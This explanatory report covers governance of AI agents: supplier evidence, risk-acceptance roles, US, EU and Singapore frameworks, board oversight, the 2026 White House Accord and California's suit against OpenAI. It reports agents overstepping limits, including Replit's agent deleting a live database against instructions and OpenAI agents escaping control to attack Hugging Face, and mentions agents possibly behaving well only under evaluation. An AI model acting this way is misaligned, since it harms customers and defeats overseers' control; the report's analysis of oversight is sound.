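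The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees, and a company must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Three months may be too long if the report concerns an agent that is still running. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would extend federal protection to people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law.

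Without waiting for legislation, a company can promise in writing not to punish anyone for reporting unexpected behaviour by an agent, whatever their job and even if they turn out to be wrong. It can also send each report to the person who keeps the incident log, so that the executive who has to approve a restart in July still sees a concern raised in May.

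## Organisations that run agents built by others

OpenAI could search its agents' logs and shut down its own models because it both built and operated them. A hospital, bank or public agency that buys an agent can do much less. It can cut off the agent's access to its own systems, but it rarely knows how the supplier trained the model, and the supplier may not tell it when the model changes.

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that reads referral letters from family doctors, marks the urgent ones and books appointments. The supplier built and tested the agent, but the hospital operates it. A hospital executive must decide whether the residual risk to patients is acceptable, even though nobody at the hospital can inspect the model.

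*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on conversations with insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, describes a growing trade in agents from outside suppliers. Some suppliers sell platforms for customers to assemble their own agents, and others send engineers to tailor an agent inside the customer's organisation. A customer can therefore run an agent without having staff who could have built it, and possibly without staff who can assess it.

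### Getting evidence from a supplier

When a hospital buys an AI agent, its programme manager gets only the evidence the contract promises, whereas a programme manager at an AI developer can ask in-house evaluators for a missing test. The list of required evidence therefore has to be ready before the hospital signs, because the supplier has much less reason to do extra work after the sale.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, gives a useful starting list in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21. It encourages agencies to document a purchased system's known capabilities and limitations, its intended use and the origin of its data, and to keep testing it in real conditions. The hospital's contract might turn this into the following:

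| Question | What the supplier provides | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent recognise urgent letters? | Share of urgent letters missed, and the number tested | The same measure on the hospital's own past letters |
| What can it reach? | A list of the tools and permissions it needs | The permissions its account really has |
| Is it still the agent the hospital tested? | Notice before the model or its instructions change | A repeat of the local test before the change takes effect |
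| What did it do? | A log of every letter and booking | Whether staff can read the log without the supplier's help |
| Can the hospital manage without it? | A way to switch it off and export the records | A rehearsal in which clerks take over for a day |

The first row covers the share of urgent letters missed because overall accuracy can be high even when the agent misses many of them. Suppose the supplier reports 99% accuracy on 10,000 letters, of which 500 were urgent. All 100 errors could be urgent letters marked as routine, in which case the agent missed one urgent letter in five.

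When an agency can't see a system's code, model or data, OMB lets it test from outside. The agency can send the system questions and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. The first method seems better for the hospital. A supplier that has seen the test letters may tune the agent to them, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and a good score then means little. The hospital should at least keep a second set of letters to itself.

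The hospital needs a fairly large test set. By the rule of three, if the agent misses none of 300 urgent letters, the hospital can rule out a miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. It can probably find 300 such letters in its archive. But if it receives 2,000 urgent letters a year, at a 1% miss rate 20 patients a year would still wait too long.

Even excellent supplier tests leave out the hospital's staff. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 ways agents could cause trouble across 2,078 computer-based job tasks. After they added a few hundred real cases, mistaken actions by agents made up about 31% of the collection, and the gradual loss of workers' skills and ability to oversee made up 21%. Most of the cases are imagined, so these percentages aren't rates of harm, though 45 workers who rated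 a sample found it plausible. At the hospital, a clerk who has stopped reading the letters won't catch the agent's mistakes.

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that an organisation take responsibility for risk work when it has enough information and capability to do it, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. This principle makes it easier to divide the checks between supplier and customer. The supplier should answer for how the model behaves when somebody hides instructions in a letter, and the hospital for what the agent's account can do to its appointment system. Without a written division, each may assume that the other has checked, as Anthropic and Irregular seem to have done.

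The supplier will sometimes refuse a request for information, often because the answer is a trade secret. The hospital can then narrow the agent's access so that the missing information matters less, or buy a different agent. If it goes ahead anyway, the acceptance record should list what the supplier withheld. The contract may require the supplier to pay compensation after an accident, but this won't shorten patients' waits for care.

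### Business owners, chief AI officers and AI risk committees

Organisations that buy agents often divide the decision among people with titles not found on a developer's launch team. The business owner, such as the hospital's head of outpatient services, is the manager who answers for the agent's work. The chief AI officer sets the rules for AI across the organisation, keeps the list of its AI systems and advises its leaders. An AI risk committee examines proposals, with members from areas such as security, law, privacy and the affected departments.

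None of these titles carries the authority to accept a risk, so the organisation has to grant it in writing, up to a stated limit. A business owner is a natural choice for small risks, since they know the work and will have to deal with the failures. But they also want the agent, because it saves them money or staff time, so if it could seriously injure patients, the decision should go to an executive responsible for more than the department's waiting list. The committee can advise that executive, but one named person should accept the risk.

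The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide to authorising agents, addresses the business owner's conflict of interest by requiring two signatures. The "deployment owner" answers for the agent's results, and the "accountable risk owner" approves the authority the organisation gives it. The second role is closer to a deciding executive than to a risk owner in the sense used earlier. The second signature helps only if the person giving it can refuse without suffering for it. The guide leaves each organisation to decide what happens when its risk owner and the person running the agent disagree, and organisations should settle this before a disagreement arises.

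Little independent research seems to exist on how common these roles are in private companies. US federal agencies must have chief AI officers, and MeriTalk, a government technology publication, has published a study based on 10 of these officers. That is far too few to show how such officers usually work, let alone how many companies have one.

### How US federal agencies accept risk

OMB's memorandum, issued on 3 April 2025, appears to be the current rule. It binds federal executive branch agencies but doesn't cover national security systems, and it gives the public no enforceable rights. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

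If an agency buys an agent to recommend which disability claims to reject, having an employee confirm each recommendation doesn't by itself remove the high-impact label, because the label can apply with or without human oversight. The label may not apply if the agent only sorts the files and employees decide on other grounds. This distinction could be hard to enforce, since an employee who follows 98% of the recommendations will still say that the decision was their own. The chief AI officer can overrule the agency's classification at any time.

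If the agent is high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the agent's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone must review the case independently before anyone accepts the risk. The National Law Review lists further requirements, including staff training, safeguards that let people intervene, and a remedy or appeal for those affected. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

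A "trained and accountable" official at the "lowest appropriate level" makes the decision. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone who is responsible for the results of the work, in practice a business owner. The chief AI officer sets up the independent review and tracks the high-impact uses. In the larger agencies, a governance board coordinates AI policy. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair.

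This is nearly the reverse of the US military's system, in which more serious risks go to more senior people. Leaving the decision to a lower-level official avoids long queues for a few signatures, and that official probably understands disability claims better than a deputy secretary does. But the official may also have a backlog of claims and a target for clearing it. Much depends on what each agency considers "appropriate" and whether its independent reviewers can get an official to take their concerns seriously.

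Only the chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, and can't delegate that power. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver covers a specific system and must be recertified every year, and the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. The previous administration's rules had a similar waiver process, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the explicit duty to disclose waivers publicly is new.

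Publicity matters because the officer's job of promoting AI conflicts with the job of deciding when an agency may skip a safeguard. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The second ground for a waiver also concerns the agency's operations, so an officer could grant one for an AI agent simply because the agency has come to depend on it.

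Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. The exemption is reasonable for a trial with 50 volunteers, but it sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot in one region could still decide thousands of claims.

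### What Singapore, the World Economic Forum, NIST and the EU ask for

In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that use agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance. The May update incorporated comments from more than 60 companies and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), added practices for agents from third parties.

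IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's access at the planning stage and to divide responsibilities clearly between their own staff and suppliers. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should check that they still do this properly, for example by recording how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the hospital's clerks approve every urgent booking within four seconds, their approval is probably not evidence of safety.

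The World Economic Forum's guide is more specific about paperwork. It calls for a single, continually updated record for each deployment, setting out what the agent may do alone, what it may do only with approval and what it may never do. The agent can't move from design to live operation until both owners have signed, and changes to its authority or setting require a new authorisation. The record is close to what a careful executive would want anyway, but the guide was a joint project with Capgemini, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, so its optimistic claims about faster deployment deserve some caution.

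The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader framework for AI risk, whose "Govern" function covers policies and responsibilities. According to Barrett and colleagues, organisations following Govern should make suitable people responsible for AI risks, train them and give them authority. They should also have policies for risks from other companies' software and data. Executive leadership is responsible for decisions about AI risk, but Govern does not prescribe a particular committee or approval form.

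Of these four, only Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is law. It applies to deployers of systems in the Act's high-risk category, such as a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

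Article 26 doesn't require a chief AI officer or a signed risk acceptance, so a bank could comply and still be unable to say who decided that the agent was safe enough. Under another article of the Act, a bank that uses a general-purpose office agent to score loan applicants may itself become the system's legal "provider", with a supplier's heavier duties.

| Framework | Main demand on the organisation using the agent | Binding? |
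|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Tests, impact assessment and independent review before a named official accepts the risk | Yes, for US federal agencies; minimum practices due by 3 April 2026 |
| Singapore (IMDA) | Limited access, agreed responsibilities and effective human approval | No |
| World Economic Forum | One authorisation record per deployment, with two owners' signatures | No |
| NIST Govern | Clear responsibilities, and policies for third-party software | No |
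| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs and suspension when a risk appears | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The EU had planned to apply Article 26 from August 2026 but postponed it. In the meantime, a buyer can make parts of the voluntary frameworks binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract, for example by requiring two weeks' notice of every model change.

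### An agent whose tasks nobody can list

All these arrangements assume that somebody can describe what they are approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that this assumption fails for a general-purpose agent, such as a "digital worker" that handles whatever its colleagues send it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary risk approval requires an assessor to examine each new activity before it starts, with its scope fully listed.
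2. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, and the same request may produce different behaviour on different days.
3. The assessor therefore can't describe or guarantee the behaviour they are supposed to approve.
4. So the assessor either refuses, or approves only a version narrow enough to list.

The Gradient Institute researchers think many agents never get past the experimental stage as a result. They give no count, but the reasoning is plausible. Narrowing works well for the hospital's referral agent, which has perhaps a dozen kinds of action, but it would remove most of the value of an agent meant to handle anything in an administrator's inbox.

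The first premise may be too strict. Employers don't list everything a new administrator might do, and an assessor can approve limits on harm without listing tasks. The hospital can't predict every email its office agent will write, but it can forbid the agent to delete records, pay anyone or write to patients. If those limits hold, the hospital can tolerate much of the uncertainty about the agent's tasks.

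However, permissions are also hard to list for a capable agent, as the stray token at PocketOS showed. An agent with a browser, an email account and access to shared files can reach a great deal through each of them. The argument against approving a broad agent is therefore strong when the agent has broad access, but rather weak when it runs in a tightly closed environment.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests two possible solutions but does not claim that either is ready. The organisation could approve the agent's plans one by one, or treat the agent like an apprentice and judge it on evidence that builds up over time.

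### Approving each plan

If the agent must submit a plan before it acts, the reviewer can assess a specific task, such as "find the 30 patients whose clinic has moved and email them the new address", without having to imagine every other task the agent might receive. The reviewer can ask whether the list of patients is right and whether the email reveals anything private.

The volume of plans makes it hard to review them all. If the hospital's office agent produces 400 plans a day and a proper review takes three minutes, the reviews take 20 hours, or nearly three people's working day. If only one plan in 20 contains a step that would be hard to undo, reviewing just those takes an hour. Someone must then set a rule for which steps count as hard to undo, and a mistake in that rule lets dangerous plans through without review.

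Reviewers can also become inattentive, as responders do after hundreds of false alarms. The same report suggests setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agent when the queue exceeds it. It also recommends planting known bad plans in the queue. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 planted plans, the executive knows that plan approval is a weak safeguard at this hospital.

The agent may also depart from the plan the reviewer approved. For example, it may find that the list of patients is out of date and look for another one. One remedy in the report is to have the agent write its plan as a small program, which separate software runs while blocking any transfer of data to a forbidden destination. This ties the agent's actions to the approved plan, but it suits routine data processing better than work in which each discovery changes the next step.

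The hospital has to decide whose approval counts. A clerk who approves a plan to email 30 patients accepts a small risk on the hospital's behalf. The executive should set the largest risk a clerk may accept, because otherwise a clerk could approve a plan to email 300,000 patients.

### Widening access as evidence accumulates

The apprentice approach gives an agent little access at first and adds more when the agent has done well. The World Economic Forum's authorisation record includes "promotion gates", which set out in advance the evidence an agent needs to get more authority. The hospital's referral agent might spend three months suggesting bookings, then make routine bookings itself, and only later move existing appointments.

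This staged approach fits how people come to trust each other, limits the damage from an early mistake, and lets the executive make several small decisions instead of one large one. But the evidence from one stage may be little help in judging the next. After 3,000 correct bookings, the hospital can be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than one booking in 1,000 wrong, but it has learned almost nothing about cancellations, because the agent has never been able to cancel anything.

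The hospital can reduce this gap by having the agent draft the next stage's actions before it is allowed to carry them out. For three months, the agent proposes cancellations, staff make their own decisions, and the hospital compares the proposals with those decisions. This tests the agent's judgement on the new task, but not what happens when a real cancellation goes wrong halfway through. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent behaves well only while its access is limited. The World Economic Forum advises testers to allow for deceptive behaviour during evaluation.

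A supplier's update can also undo months of evidence. An apprentice who returns from a holiday is still the same person, but an agent may return from an update with a different model. The hospital would then need to repeat its main tests and perhaps move the agent back a stage. For this reason, advance notice of updates may be the most valuable item in the contract. (A buyer with little bargaining power may not get it, in which case it should be slow to widen the agent's access at all.)

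The comparison with an apprentice also fails on responsibility because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. A promoted apprentice takes on some of the blame for later mistakes, but when an agent gets more authority, all of the responsibility stays with the people who granted it. Each promotion therefore needs a named person who is responsible for it.

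Widening access works best for frequent actions that are easy to reverse, because evidence builds up quickly and mistakes do little harm. Rare actions that are hard to reverse happen too seldom to establish a record, so approving plans works better for them. A general-purpose agent does both kinds of work, so the hospital would probably need both methods, and it should still keep the agent away from anything that neither method can cover.

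### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had been using the agent to build an application, and he later recovered the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the case, which is known mainly from Lemkin's posts on X.

Lemkin was the business owner, the operator and the approver, but he could only forbid changes by instructing the agent not to make them. Replit had the power to enforce that ban. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also said it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes but not make them.

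The planning mode requires a customer who stays in it to take a separate approval step before the agent can alter anything. But customers had to wait for the supplier to make this change. A hospital with a similar agent shouldn't have to wait for an accident before asking for the same separation. Before signing, it can test whether the agent can write to live data in planning mode.

It is much harder to find a public account of a bank, hospital or agency that changed who must approve its agents after an incident. Such changes have probably happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that organisations have reputational reasons to keep failures private, and that public databases mostly record harms that are already known. Buyers can partly make up for the lack of public accounts by requiring suppliers to tell them about serious incidents at other customers, with names removed.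 The hospital's programme manager would then learn of a deletion elsewhere in time to check the permissions of the hospital's own agent.

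## How boards, auditors and the law hold executives to account

Approval records, independent reviews and stop rules work only if executives follow them. Boards, auditors, regulators and courts have some power over executives who don't, but they mostly use it after something has gone wrong.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A person responsible for a task has a duty to do it, while a person accountable for an outcome has to explain it and face the consequences, whoever did the work. If someone is legally liable, a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay compensation.

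Suppose the executive at the invented company approves the coding agent for 20 sessions a day. In the sixth week the agent deletes 300 customers' records, and the company can't restore them because the restore test covered only half the database. The executive was responsible for the decision and is accountable for the result, so the directors can demand an explanation, cancel a bonus or dismiss the executive. But the executive probably isn't liable. The customers have contracts with the company, so they claim against it, and the executive didn't lie to them or personally break a law.

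The law treats a company as separate from the people who run it, so executives are often not personally liable for what the company does. An executive who takes part in a fraud can be liable alongside the company. But accepting an agent's residual risk is usually a matter of judgement, so executives answer for it mainly to their board.

### What a board can and cannot see

Directors can ask for almost any document in the company, question its staff and hire their own advisers, but in practice they work part-time and read what executives send them. If a safety committee meets four times a year for three hours and the company makes 40 high-risk deployments a year, the committee has at most 18 minutes for each.

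Directors can sensibly use that time to look for patterns, such as how often executives overruled an evaluator or let an approval run past its end date. They can't tell from a summary which caveats somebody removed before it reached them, and they can't ask about something they have never heard of. In June 2026, a director of OpenAI would have needed a tip from someone inside the company to know that agents were using an unapproved message board.

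As a remedy that takes little effort, the committee could pick one approval at random each quarter, read the evaluators' original report instead of the memo, and talk to the evaluators without the executive in the room. Sampling would miss most bad decisions, but executives wouldn't know which approval the committee would pick.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors formally had more power over their chief executive in 2023 than most boards have, because a non-profit controlled the company and investors couldn't vote the directors out. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was removed as chair and resigned from the company the same day. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details.

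By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

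Helen Toner, one of those three, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary. According to that summary, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, that Altman's conduct hadn't required his dismissal, and that worries about product safety hadn't caused it. Toner's account and the review's conclusion can both be true, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them may lose trust in that person without having a particular unsafe product in mind.

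OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its employees or Microsoft's computers. The employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by explaining so little that people who might have supported them had no evidence to judge. Companies dismiss chief executives every year without a revolt, so this one case can't show that boards are powerless. But it suggests that the power to hold back a single launch may be more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because directors can use it without risking the whole company.

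### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length. The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed dates (CNA, 2026).

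| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and get problems fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
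| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The last layer, the committee, is probably the most useful for holding executives to account. It hears directly from the auditors and the people who run the controls, so it doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's version of events. It also has the least firm deadline, which is odd because convening a few directors should be easier than building a monitoring system. The companies also made the committee responsible for getting problems fixed, but didn't state that it could halt a model in the meantime.

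*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would meet the deadline. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, and they accepted in the text that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

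Associated Press notes that the companies were already doing some of this. OpenAI, for instance, has had a board safety committee since 2024. Setting dates is still an improvement, because on 1 February 2027 a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met.

### Evaluators inside the company

By late November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups, and it linked these agreements to its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still training. According to ITPro, the assessors can access source code, training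 data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model), depending on what each evaluation needs. They can also talk to the engineers who did the work.

That is far more than outsiders usually get when they test a finished model. An evaluator who can see which behaviour the training rewarded may be able to explain a failure as well as report it. But all four groups will study models, tests and safeguards, and none of the agreements, as OpenAI has described them, covers whether executives read the results or recorded their reasons for overruling them. Checking that would require the approval records and written dissents. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work sounds closer to consulting than to an audit.

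Anthropic chose the large consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work and that Anthropic will pay for it. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

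Financial auditing has been through this dispute. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts that Andersen's audits hadn't revealed. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same client. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, because auditors tend to avoid challenging a chief executive who can end their contract.

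The case for Accenture rests mostly on its capacity. Few organisations can put dozens of technical staff inside an AI developer for years, and many that can do so also help customers deploy AI. The specialist non-profits are small. Anthropic is discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

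The evaluators who signed the letter still seem right about Accenture. A consultancy that is paid to help customers adopt a developer's models loses some of that business if it reports that the models are dangerous. If Anthropic keeps the arrangement, its directors should choose the evaluator and set the fee, and Accenture should publish how much it earns from the rest of the relationship.

An unpaid evaluator's work can also have limits. METR took no fee for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR examined only whether the model could speed up AI research, and warned that its summary didn't assess the model's alignment. A board member who reads "METR assessed the model" in a memo might easily assume that the assessment covered alignment.

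### Binding rules in Europe, California and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those that could cause large-scale harm. The Code of Practice of 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it meets the Act in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

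According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk at every level of the company. A board committee or independent body oversees the work, at least one senior manager supports and monitors it, and someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the process is adequate. These people must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Signatories also promise a healthy risk culture, which includes letting staff challenge decisions about risk.

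That would fill several gaps in the companies' own frameworks. When the Future of Life Institute compared documents from 2025, it found no oversight body in xAI's framework and no audit function in xAI's or Meta's. Some of those documents have since changed. The code also requires signatories to keep records of important risk decisions for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Executives who know that a regulator may read their memos years later have some reason to make sure the memos state what the risks were.

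California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow it. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about whether the company is following its framework.

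SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, which gives companies a reason to keep them vague, since a vague promise is hard to break. It doesn't require a named person to accept a risk. It treats a loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when someone dies or is injured, though a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. An agent's break-in to another company's servers is therefore not automatically reportable.

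Illinois has its own measure on developers' internal governance, SB 315, so a developer may need one set of procedures that meets the requirements of more than one state.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts have spent 30 years working out when directors are personally liable for failing to notice trouble. The leading case concerned Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to them. Later judges said directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

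Both require bad faith, not just carelessness. Judges have called this one of the hardest claims in company law to win, and for years shareholders almost never got past the first stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it a little easier for shareholders to sue directors over poor oversight. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that managers had received worrying test results, but that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. Blue Bell replied that its managers handled food safety and that government inspectors visited. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors needed their own system for monitoring it. The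 parties later settled for $60 million, so no trial decided whether the directors were liable.

By the same reasoning, keeping agents under control looks mission critical for a company whose models can attack computer networks. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on that yet. If one does, the board committees in the White House Accord could matter more than voluntary promises normally do. A committee that receives auditors' reports is decent evidence that a company has a working oversight system. A company that promised a committee but never convened it would be in a worse position.

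In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to executives in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that executives, like directors, must watch for warning signs and report them upwards, generally within their own area. A head of safety systems at an AI company would therefore have to report alarming evaluation results but wouldn't be responsible for overseeing the accounts. The court later dismissed the claim against Fairhurst on procedural grounds, after dismissing the case against the directors.

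The Delaware duty is a limited check on risky deployments because it applies most clearly to breaking the law. In 2009 the court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for misjudging the risk of mortgage investments, because judges don't want to second-guess business decisions. An executive who knowingly accepts a lawful but foolish risk is probably not liable either. SB 53 may change this, since a developer that ignores its own published framework can now be breaking the law.

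These claims are also limited because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. A hospital that lost its records to another company's agent would get nothing from such a claim. The directors may not pay the money themselves. After two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid.

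### Named managers at British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, very few senior British bankers faced penalties, partly because responsibility for bad decisions was spread across so many committees. The Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, starts by assigning responsibility to named individuals. Regulators must approve each senior manager before they take the job. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these statements fit together, so that every important area has a named manager.

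If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is also a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The case most like an AI launch is the bank TSB's transfer of customer accounts in April 2018 to a new platform run by a sister company. Many customers couldn't use their accounts afterwards, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the sister company's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB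 checked them properly. Anyone who approves an AI agent based only on a supplier's safety report could fail in the same way.

Copying the whole regime would be difficult. Regulators know roughly what reasonable steps look like in banking, but AI companies still disagree about what counts as a sufficient test, and a regulator that guessed wrong would be punishing people for disagreeing with it. The statements of responsibilities would be much easier to copy and wouldn't need a new law. Risk ownership was one of the weakest parts of AI companies' frameworks when researchers scored them in 2025, and a one-page statement for each senior manager would do much to fix that.

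### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public by promising constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times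 during testing but refused to give details. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

Some of this will be easier to prove than the rest. OpenAI itself has published the missed warnings. The 80 losses of control are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. The two sides' accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but in its technical report OpenAI credits its own responders with making the connection.

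California is suing OpenAI under two old, general laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

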